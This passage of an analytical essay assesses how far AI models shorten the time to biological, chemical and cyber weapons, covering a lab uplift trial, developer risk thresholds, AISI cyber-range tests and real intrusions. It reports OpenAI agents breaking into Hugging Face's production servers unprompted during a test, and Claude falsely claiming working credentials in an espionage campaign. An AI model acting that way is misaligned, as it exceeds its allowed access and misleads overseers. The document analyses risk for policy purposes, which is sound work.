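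The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 participants to use both AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out which materials they needed, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Before the trial, the researchers registered their main question, how many participants would complete the middle three tasks.

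Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the group without AI. That gap fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it among participants who attended nearly every session.

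Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five in a single statistical model, which estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might reduce success by a quarter or more than double it. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 85 per cent. This analysis is more sensitive than the original comparison but less reliable, because the researchers chose the method after seeing how low the completion rates were.

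### What the null result can show

Nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks. One more success in the AI group would have made the two groups practically level, and two would have put that group ahead. A result that depends on so few people cannot show that AI has no effect.

The researchers had planned for a much higher success rate, assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would succeed. Specialists and experienced forecasters, asked separately, predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

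The result is still good evidence against a very large effect. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference between the groups, calculated from the trial's counts, runs from about ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better. The increase of more than twenty points that the planners had in mind is far outside that interval.

The trial also measured partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. AI users who succeeded in growing cells also tended to do so about six days sooner on the researchers' measure. This is a rare direct measurement of time saved, but it applies to only one task, and the researchers found no significant difference in the time taken to complete the core sequence.

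AI seems to have helped most where participants needed step-by-step instructions. Assembling DNA was harder, because the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but chose the right materials about as often. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

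YouTube's popularity fits Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about tacit knowledge, since a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. But the trial also produced some evidence against her argument. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells in a few weeks without one.

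The trial did not require participants to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and the DNA task was simpler than it would be in real work. But a real group could spend longer than eight weeks, recruit someone with more experience or keep going after most people would have stopped. A low average success rate among paid volunteers may be a poor guide to what an unusually talented and determined person could do.

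The models were also old by the standards of late 2026. The last model added, Claude Opus 4.1, arrived four days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Anthropic has tested much newer models with human participants, but the exercises it reports ended in written plans, so they are no substitute for repeating the laboratory trial.

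### How developers rate their own models

AI developers test their models before release and compare the results with thresholds they set themselves. The first high ratings for biological risk were precautionary. In Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, released that May, the company could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help with biological weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards. OpenAI followed in July with a precautionary "High" rating for biological and chemical capability. A precautionary rating means that a developer cannot rule out a danger and acts as if it existed, even if no one has demonstrated it.

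Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, obtain and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

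Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It bases much of this judgment on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had tested a few weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that kept that model below CB-2.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes the model's weaknesses in this area. The model rarely produced new ideas and tended to return to the same design however users phrased their requests. It also showed poor strategic judgement and was too confident about technical details, including some figures for yields and doses that turned out to be guesses. It told users that practical obstacles were not a problem, then readily changed its plans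 when challenged.

An adviser like this would be most useful to someone who could already spot its mistakes. Anthropic found that knowledgeable users tended to catch errors, while others carried them into their plans. Aum's leaders ignored their own scientists' warnings and might have welcomed an adviser that told them their plans would work.

The main results for Mythos 5.1 below the second threshold were as follows.

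| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Biology experts rate its help from 0 to 4 | Median of 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time |
| Chemistry experts use the same scale | Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist; one gave it 0 |
| Two long virology tasks on a computer | 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58, against an average of 0.22 for human experts |
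| Designing DNA orders to pass suppliers' safety screening | Met every criterion for one of ten pathogens |

Anthropic doubts that the DNA test reliably predicts whether the designs would work, and plans to drop it. The virology score is impressive, but earlier models also beat experts on biology tests and then gave the novices in the Boston trial little measurable help. Someone who knows enough to ask precise questions may get much more from the same model than a beginner.

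The evidence for CB-1 is therefore suggestive. Anthropic writes in its summary that it judges Mythos 5.1 to have CB-1 capabilities. In the fuller discussion, it writes more cautiously that it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes the threshold, and that it treats its strongest models as passing it as a precaution. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same two ratings in July 2026. It was less worried about Sonnet 5, a less capable model, which it thought would give only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons.

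Neither threshold specifies how long making a weapon would take. A model could count as significant help whether it enabled a graduate to make a known weapon in six months or in five years. Latency, as defined here, requires a stated time, so a CB-1 rating alone cannot show how close anyone is to a weapon.

### How much outsiders have checked

Outside specialists contributed to many of Anthropic's tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, helped develop the virology tests, and Frontier Design Group ran an exercise with biologists. Outside experts also took part in attempts to produce dangerous plans with the model. But Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and made the final judgement. For Mythos 5.1, it disclosed no outside assessment of its overall conclusion on chemical and biological weapons.

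Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, among the outside groups that evaluated the model before release. METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 were about automating AI research, so its involvement with Opus 5.5 does not show that it checked the weapons ratings.

Some of the evidence is also so thin that one person's view matters a good deal. Only three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1, and they disagreed almost as much as the scale allowed. The decision about CB-2 depends heavily on such opinions, because a high test score cannot show that a model has replaced a world-leading specialist.

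Published scores can be hard to reconcile with the safeguards. The blogger thezvi asked in *Claude Opus 5* why Fable 5 needed stricter biology filters than Opus 5 when Opus 5 looked marginally better at virology than Mythos 5, the less restricted form of Fable 5. Anthropic's explanation was that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and overcomplicated tasks. Those may be real limitations, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much they would hinder a weapons programme.

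The second threshold has also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new weapons. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, the earlier wording focused on help to moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new wording requires the model to stand in for a world-leading specialist from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test seems harder for a model to meet. Comparing ratings from before and after the change could therefore make progress look slower than it was.

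### MegaSyn and the time needed to design a chemical

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes the best-known experiment on AI and chemical weapons, which predates the current general-purpose models. Researchers at a drug company changed their design software, MegaSyn, to reward molecules for predicted toxicity instead of penalising them.

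In less than six hours, the program proposed tens of thousands of molecules, including known chemical weapons and new structures that it predicted would be even more toxic. Nobody made or tested any of them, and the researchers withheld details that would have helped someone copy the work. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, sensibly concludes that the experiment showed how easily people could redirect such software, but did not show that the new molecules were toxic.

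We can also infer little about conversion time from a design time of a few hours. Chemists had discovered sarin decades before Aum used it, so software that designed molecules instantly would not have shortened the year or so the cult needed.

A long list of candidates could create more work for a group that wanted a new agent. A laboratory that made and tested one molecule a day would need 27 years to get through ten thousand. In practice it would test only those that looked best, so the time saved would depend on how accurately the software ranked them. Because a usable weapon needs more than toxicity, someone would then have to work out how to produce the chosen molecule in quantity, keep it stable and spread it.

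Since 2022, general-purpose models have become able to discuss the later stages as well as the choice of molecule, and people can now question them in ordinary language. But someone with good advice about production still has to build a working factory, which Aum failed to do.

Specialised models have also become better at prediction, especially in biology. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* discusses models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, instead of ordinary text. They can increasingly predict results that scientists used to get through trial and error, including some animal experiments. This could shorten testing as well as design. A weapons programme would still need to confirm the most important predictions, and a wrong prediction could waste months.

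There is still much less evidence about AI assistance with chemical weapons than with biological ones. The Boston trial and most of Anthropic's automated tests concern biology. Aum's experience suggests that this focus may not match where advice would be most useful, since the cult came far closer to its aims with chemical weapons.

### From test results to a risk estimate

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how much more likely an attack becomes if an AI model enables more people to make a virus. Righetti wrote the report for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, and was also a senior author on the Boston trial.

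Righetti considers only "lone wolves", by which he means one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Aum Shinrikyo had too many members to fit this definition. In his scenario, the lone wolves make a virus that starts an epidemic and kills more than 10,000 people. He chose them partly because they are among the least capable attackers today, so AI could make a bigger difference to what they can do.

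He identifies three kinds of help that could matter: finding a virus able to cause an epidemic, learning the laboratory skills to make it, and planning an attack without being stopped. His main scenario combines the second and third. It assumes that a randomised trial has found that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that an expert panel has judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

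The calculation has six inputs. The first four differ between groups of people, and the table gives Righetti's rounded estimates before and after AI reaches that level.

| Input | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make the virus in a laboratory | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
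| Share whom others would catch or stop | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Share of able people who would try each year, per million | 0.3, unchanged | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |

Righetti multiplies the number of people by the share who are able, then removes those whom others would stop, which gives the number who could succeed. Multiplying that by the share who would try gives the expected number of attempts that reach the point of release. He then applies the last two inputs, a 20 per cent chance that an attack grows into an epidemic and about 2.5 million deaths if it does. He ran the calculation many times with values drawn from ranges, so multiplying the rounded figures by hand gives noticeably different totals.

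In his results, the number of people who could make such a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone-wolf attack rises about sevenfold, from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent. The risk grows less than the number of people because most of those who gain the ability belong to groups that are less likely to try.

Righetti estimates an average of about 2,000 deaths a year before the change and 14,000 after it. In most years nobody would die from such an attack, and the average comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. He values the increase at roughly $100 billion a year, the level OpenAI's safety framework uses to define severe harm. If AI also helped people find suitable viruses, his estimate would rise to 50,000 deaths a year.

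Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. His 90 per cent range for the yearly chance with AI runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent, and the lower end is no higher than his central estimate without AI. Six specialists and five people with strong forecasting records reviewed his report and made their own estimates. Their median estimate was that AI increases the chance from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. This is fairly close to his figures but doesn't independently confirm them, because the reviewers were working from his report.

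The weakest input is probably the share of people who would try. Righetti has to estimate this tiny share without a record of comparable attacks to count. If his estimates for every group were off by a factor of ten, the yearly risk would be off by about the same factor. He also assumes that AI would double this share for everyone except the biology PhDs. Laboratory tests cannot check that assumption because it concerns people's motives and confidence.

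Righetti also reports that experts disagree about how likely known candidate viruses are to cause an epidemic if released. His table is surprisingly cautious in keeping the share of people whom others would stop the same, even though the scenario includes advice on avoiding detection.

The Boston trial comes closest to testing the assumed gain in skill. Its interval, from about ten points worse to seven points better, narrowly excludes the ten-point gain, which suggests that mid-2025 models had not reached Righetti's laboratory threshold. The comparison is imperfect because making influenza from start to finish would be harder than the trial's separate tasks, but a real attacker would have more than eight weeks.

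Righetti's method helps show which assumptions cause disagreement, but it can't be used to estimate how long an attacker would take. It calculates a chance per year and has no input for the length of each stage, so two models that produced the same risk could imply very different conversion and warning times.

### Help for state programmes

The Boston trial is a poor guide to how much AI would help a state programme, because a novice lacks basic skills, while a government can hire trained biologists and chemists, build them laboratories and give them years to work. For chemical weapons, *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* similarly distinguishes between ordinary people, committed small groups such as Aum, and states. States are the hardest to restrain by technical means, because they may be able to recreate restricted data and models.

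The closest published test is an exercise that Frontier Design Group ran for Anthropic with Mythos 5.1. It paired five PhD-level biologists with specialists in using AI. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had plant disease experts, and the other three had general microbiologists.

The expert teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from experts. The best general team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. The experts were still better at noticing small technical problems, including one trade-off that the model had missed.

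This is fairly good evidence that AI can partly make up for a missing specialist when a team is planning research. The Soviet programme might have valued such help after Lysenko left it short of geneticists. But the exercise involved five teams, a defensive task and no laboratory work. It also had no comparison group without AI, so it cannot show how much of the teams' success was due to the model.

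Other evidence is less direct. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it wrote that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, even though it judged the model below CB-2. Neither that judgement nor the biology experts' ratings of Mythos 5.1 can be converted into weeks or months.

Skilled scientists seem to have tried to use AI for worrying work. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026), Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That wording covers peaceful research as well as deliberate weapons work. The scientists' use of the models also does not show that it brought anyone closer to a weapon.

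For now, AI probably saves a competent state programme the most time in planning, where experts found Mythos 5.1 very reliable for reviewing published research. Better predictions may also reduce the number of experiments the programme needs. There is much less evidence that AI speeds up production at scale, and almost none that it speeds up delivery. Iraq's inefficient bombs and the Soviet Union's limited means of reaching the United States were problems in those later stages. If production or delivery is the bottleneck, a programme could finish planning months earlier and still field its weapon on nearly the same date.

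## AI systems that carry out cyberattacks

A group with good advice about biology or chemistry still needs materials, a laboratory and a way to spread the agent. A cyberattack requires writing software, testing it on computers and sending it over a network, all of which a capable AI model can do itself. The conversion time from general ability to use is therefore shorter for cyberattacks than for biological or chemical weapons, though not necessarily almost zero.

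That conclusion is roughly right for some attacks and badly wrong for others. Breaking into a poorly defended company takes much less preparation than shutting down a particular country's power grid on the day a war starts. Most of the new evidence about AI concerns the first kind of attack.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, and an exploit is code that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's makers do not yet know about, so they have had no chance to fix it.

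### Attacks on practice networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on practice networks known as cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

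In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished 3 of 10 attempts on a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. AISI pointed out that a developer can gain substantial capability without releasing a new model. Outsiders who count only releases could miss such gains.

Both ranges were easy targets because the attack started inside the network, nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that it was uncertain how the model would do against better-defended ones.

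AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range has stronger protections, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed.

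| Date of result | Range | Model | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one that an unrelated fault cut short |
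| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These figures exclude the far larger cost of developing the models, but they are tiny compared with the price of a skilled team.

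The models had no instructions beyond the goal. They produced hypotheses about how the network's services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. This behaviour matters for conversion time because people attacking an unfamiliar system spend much of their effort on this kind of research.

Several test conditions still favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards. A configuration mistake also gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the researchers as calling this "a position of assumed compromise". The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an intrusion, and it lacked the latest software fixes. It was also small, with no real users and none of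 the cloud services that most organisations now rely on.

Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

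Both of Haigh's judgements seem reasonable. The test's weaknesses leave a lot of doubt about well-defended targets, but much less about the many organisations whose networks are less secure than Zero Energy.

### How fast the models are improving

AISI also tracks progress with shorter, separate tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. Under its standard test conditions, this was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task models can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024.

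After a year, the tasks would be nearly three times as long if their length doubled every 8 months, and almost six times as long if it doubled every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, though the institute could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

Part of the difficulty is that the test has become too easy for the models. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, but it makes every model look weaker than it is. AISI also timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

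Other measurements show a broadly similar pace. The AI safety group Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR's results for ordinary software work imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months.

Task length measures only how much skilled work a task contains, so none of these figures is a conversion time. A model that can do longer tasks needs less human help during an attack, but it may still have to wait for information or access that it can't get by doing more work.

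### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is at this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention;
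- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Astra got a perfect score on a test of developing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on the new test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

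Irregular, an outside company, also found a large improvement when it tested the models' ability to attack current commercial software and hardware in which it had planted no flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for Astra on the easiest challenges, and from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones.

The evidence for the first condition is strong but limited. Browsers and operating systems are among the best-protected software, and flaws in them affect an enormous number of computers. But the condition refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI describes tests on only a few products, so the rating depends on a judgement that Astra would do as well on other systems. OpenAI limits access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and the rating describes what Astra could do without those limits.

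OpenAI's cyberattack threshold, like Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, doesn't specify a time. But it comes closer to describing a weapon, because its second condition is the attack itself.

### Attacks on real organisations

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded against only a small number of them. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating it and closing accounts.

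Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, describes the campaign as a shift from AI assisting hackers to AI acting as the operator. That is fair for the technical work, but people chose the targets and built the system that directed Claude. Anthropic did not disclose how long that system took to build, the figure that would matter most for conversion time.

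The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved even less human direction. OpenAI's agents, AI models that use software tools on their own, broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had not told them to attack the company and did not know about the breach until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

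The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected with test questions and answers. It found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

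Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, puts the campaign at about four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face. It is hard to give a conversion time for an attack that nobody decided to make, but the incident shows that models can get from a test environment into a real company's production systems within days, with no preparation aimed at that company.

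Warning time was effectively zero. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but only after the agents were inside. It still did not know which model was responsible when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI, which was running the agents, had the best chance of noticing earlier. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing.

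More attacks followed in the autumn. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* describes a major AI-fuelled attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and some of the department's online services were down for days. ITPro also reports that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may be because victims looked harder for signs of AI, and the number of reports does not measure how much of each attack a model carried out.

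### What a dependable military capability requires

These incidents suggest a conversion time of hours or days for one kind of attack. Someone with a capable model, no effective safeguards and no strong preference about whom to attack could probably break into some organisation almost at once. This comes close to the definition of a fielded weapon, because the model would work, the internet would deliver the attack, and the person would need little training.

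A military commander usually needs a cyberattack to affect a particular target at a particular time, often alongside other forces, without spreading to hospitals or allies. The commander also needs to know beforehand whether it is likely to work. In past operations, meeting these requirements took months or years.

| Case | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, against Iran's centrifuges | Work began by about 2005; the first known version was in use by November 2007 | Probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in 2009–10 |
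| Ukraine's power grid, December 2015 | At least six months inside the companies' networks | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours |
| American task force against Islamic State, 2016 | About six months from its creation to its main operation | Disrupted the group's online propaganda |
| Ukraine's power grid, October 2022 | About four months from the first known access | A power cut during Russian missile strikes |
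| US Cyber Mission Force, 2013–18 | About five years to bring 133 teams to full readiness | A standing force |

The periods start from different points, and only the American ones begin with something like an official decision. For the attacks in Ukraine, investigators could date the intruders' access but not the order to prepare an attack, so the full conversion times were probably longer.

Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, shows that getting access to a network is only part of a cyberattack. The software had to damage centrifuges while making their operation look normal to the staff. Its designers needed to know how the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, were arranged and how they would respond. The journalist David Sanger reported in *Confront and Conceal* (2012) that the designers tested the software on centrifuges of the same type,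 including some that Libya had given up. A model might have written the code much faster, but somebody would still have had to obtain the centrifuges and learn about the plant.

Testing also matters because failures are common. In December 2016 attackers struck Ukraine's grid again and cut off part of Kyiv for about an hour. Joe Slowik, an analyst at the security company Dragos, concluded in 2019 that they had probably meant to cause lasting physical damage but failed because of mistakes in their software. If he is right, a capable group with another year of experience still made mistakes that limited it to a shorter power cut than the one it caused in 2015.

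There is some evidence that preparation was getting faster even without frontier models. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, investigated the October 2022 attack and thought the group might have developed the final, grid-specific part in as little as two months. By then the group had been practising on Ukrainian power companies for at least seven years, which probably explains much of its speed.

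AI might shorten these periods. Intruders spend much of their time inside a network finding out what is there and how it works, and the Astra models did this on Zero Energy in a day or two. But AISI could restart the exercise whenever a run failed, whereas on a real grid, an experiment that goes wrong may alert the operators or cause the power cut too early, and the attacker may not get back in.

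Working fast can also make an attacker easier to notice. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by OpenAI's agents, and its detection system flagged the intrusion after connecting several suspicious signals. A military force that wants to stay hidden until a crisis has reason to go slowly, even if its software can work fast. Levite and Dalton expect similar caution from secret nuclear programmes.

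Most of the work in a cyberattack can be staying undetected. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to be ready to disrupt them in a conflict. China denies this. Hackers can lose such access when equipment is replaced, passwords are changed or staff notice something odd. A model could help them keep it, but it cannot give a government five years of undetected access on the day the government decides it wants it.

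### Why states struggle to build cyber forces

Max Smeets, a political scientist at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, studied the organisations behind such operations in *No Shortcuts* (2022). Dozens of states have created military cyber commands, but he found that few have achieved much with them. He groups a force's needs into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. Infrastructure includes both the computers from which operators run an attack and practice networks for testing and training.

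Smeets considers people the most important of the five and thinks public debate pays too much attention to exploits. A force needs skilled hackers, but also linguists, lawyers, analysts who understand the target, and commanders who know what to ask for. Many governments struggle to recruit and keep these people. They also have to decide how the new command should work with the intelligence agency that already has the best hackers and access. The agency's officers may not want to risk exposing that access for a military operation.

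The American campaign against Islamic State in 2016 had this problem even with the resources of the world's largest cyber force. Officials had to settle disagreements with other agencies, some of which were gathering intelligence from the same computers, and had to consider that many of the servers were in third countries. A model that found vulnerabilities faster would not have settled these disputes, because they were about priorities and law.

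Smeets wrote before any model could carry out a long attack, so his conclusions may need revision. AI now does much of the work of the technical staff he considered scarce. The best real example is the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, in which a few people making occasional decisions kept up operations against about 30 organisations. A small country that could never recruit hundreds of hackers might now need far fewer.

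His broader argument is stronger. If exploits and tools become cheap, intelligence, access and organisation will account for more of the remaining time. States that already have these will probably benefit first, because they can use a new model in an existing unit. This fits the NCSC's expectation, reported in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, that repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure in the next two years would probably come from Russia, China or other hostile states.

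The opposite view is that many attackers do not need a dependable military force. A government or criminal group willing to damage any hospitals or companies that happen to be vulnerable does not need target intelligence, years of access or most of the lawyers. Smeets's obstacles matter little for such an attacker, and the conversion time may be short. The attack could still do great harm, though the attacker would have limited control over where and how much.

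### How long an exploit keeps its value

Japan's plutonium will stay usable in a bomb for many years, but an exploit can become nearly useless in a day if the software's maker fixes the flaw and users install the fix. Smeets calls cyber weapons "transitory" for this reason in an earlier article, *A Matter of Time* (2018).

The best data on how long zero-day vulnerabilities last come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute. The study covers more than 200 exploits for zero-days, many of which were still secret. The vulnerabilities remained unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted less than about eighteen months and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days after someone had found the flaw.

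An attacker can lose an exploit when someone else finds the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart estimated that this happened to about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile each year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used different data and found that researchers independently rediscovered 15 to 20 per cent of vulnerabilities within a year. A government with 20 stored exploits would lose about one a year at the lower rate and three or four at the higher. It would also lose some through use, because the victim of an attack may work out how it was done.

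Models like Astra probably raise the rate of rediscovery. If several companies and governments search the same software with similar models, they are likely to find many of the same flaws, and some of them will report what they find. OpenAI began reporting the two zero-days from Astra's test to the software's maintainers. Any government that had been saving either flaw could no longer use it against users who installed the fix.

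A stockpile of exploits from 2025 may be of little use by 2027, but a team or model that can find and exploit a new flaw within days can replace what it loses. A latent cyber capability may therefore depend more on the capacity to make exploits than on the number in store. Similarly, the ability to gain new access probably matters more than existing access, which disappears when a victim rebuilds its machines and changes its credentials, as Hugging Face did.

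That capacity also loses its value over time, though more slowly. A model is useful for finding zero-days only while it can find flaws that defenders have missed, and defenders with a better model may fix the flaws the older one could have found. An attacker would then have to keep up with the most advanced models to keep the same capability. Cyber latency therefore depends on other people's progress in a way that latency based on a store of plutonium does not.

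Old exploits keep some of their value, however. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw that the US National Security Agency had reportedly been exploiting for years. Hackers published the agency's exploit the following month, and in May a program called WannaCry used it to infect hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had not installed the fix. A published fix can even help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. Astra's perfect score on known vulnerabilities suggests that models will shorten the time defenders have to install a fix before someone can exploit the flaw.

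### Defenders use the same models

The strongest objection to treating a cyber-capable model as a latent weapon is that the model is just as useful to the people being attacked. A software company can use it to search its own code for flaws before release, working from source code and design documents that outsiders lack. Once the company fixes a flaw, no attacker can use it. In principle, a company that searches as hard as its attackers do could eventually leave them little to find.

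Hugging Face's response is a real example of AI helping defenders. The company discovered the intrusion through a monitoring system that used language models to separate important warnings from routine noise. It then had AI agents analyse the record of the attack, and they reconstructed what had happened in hours instead of the days it would normally have taken.

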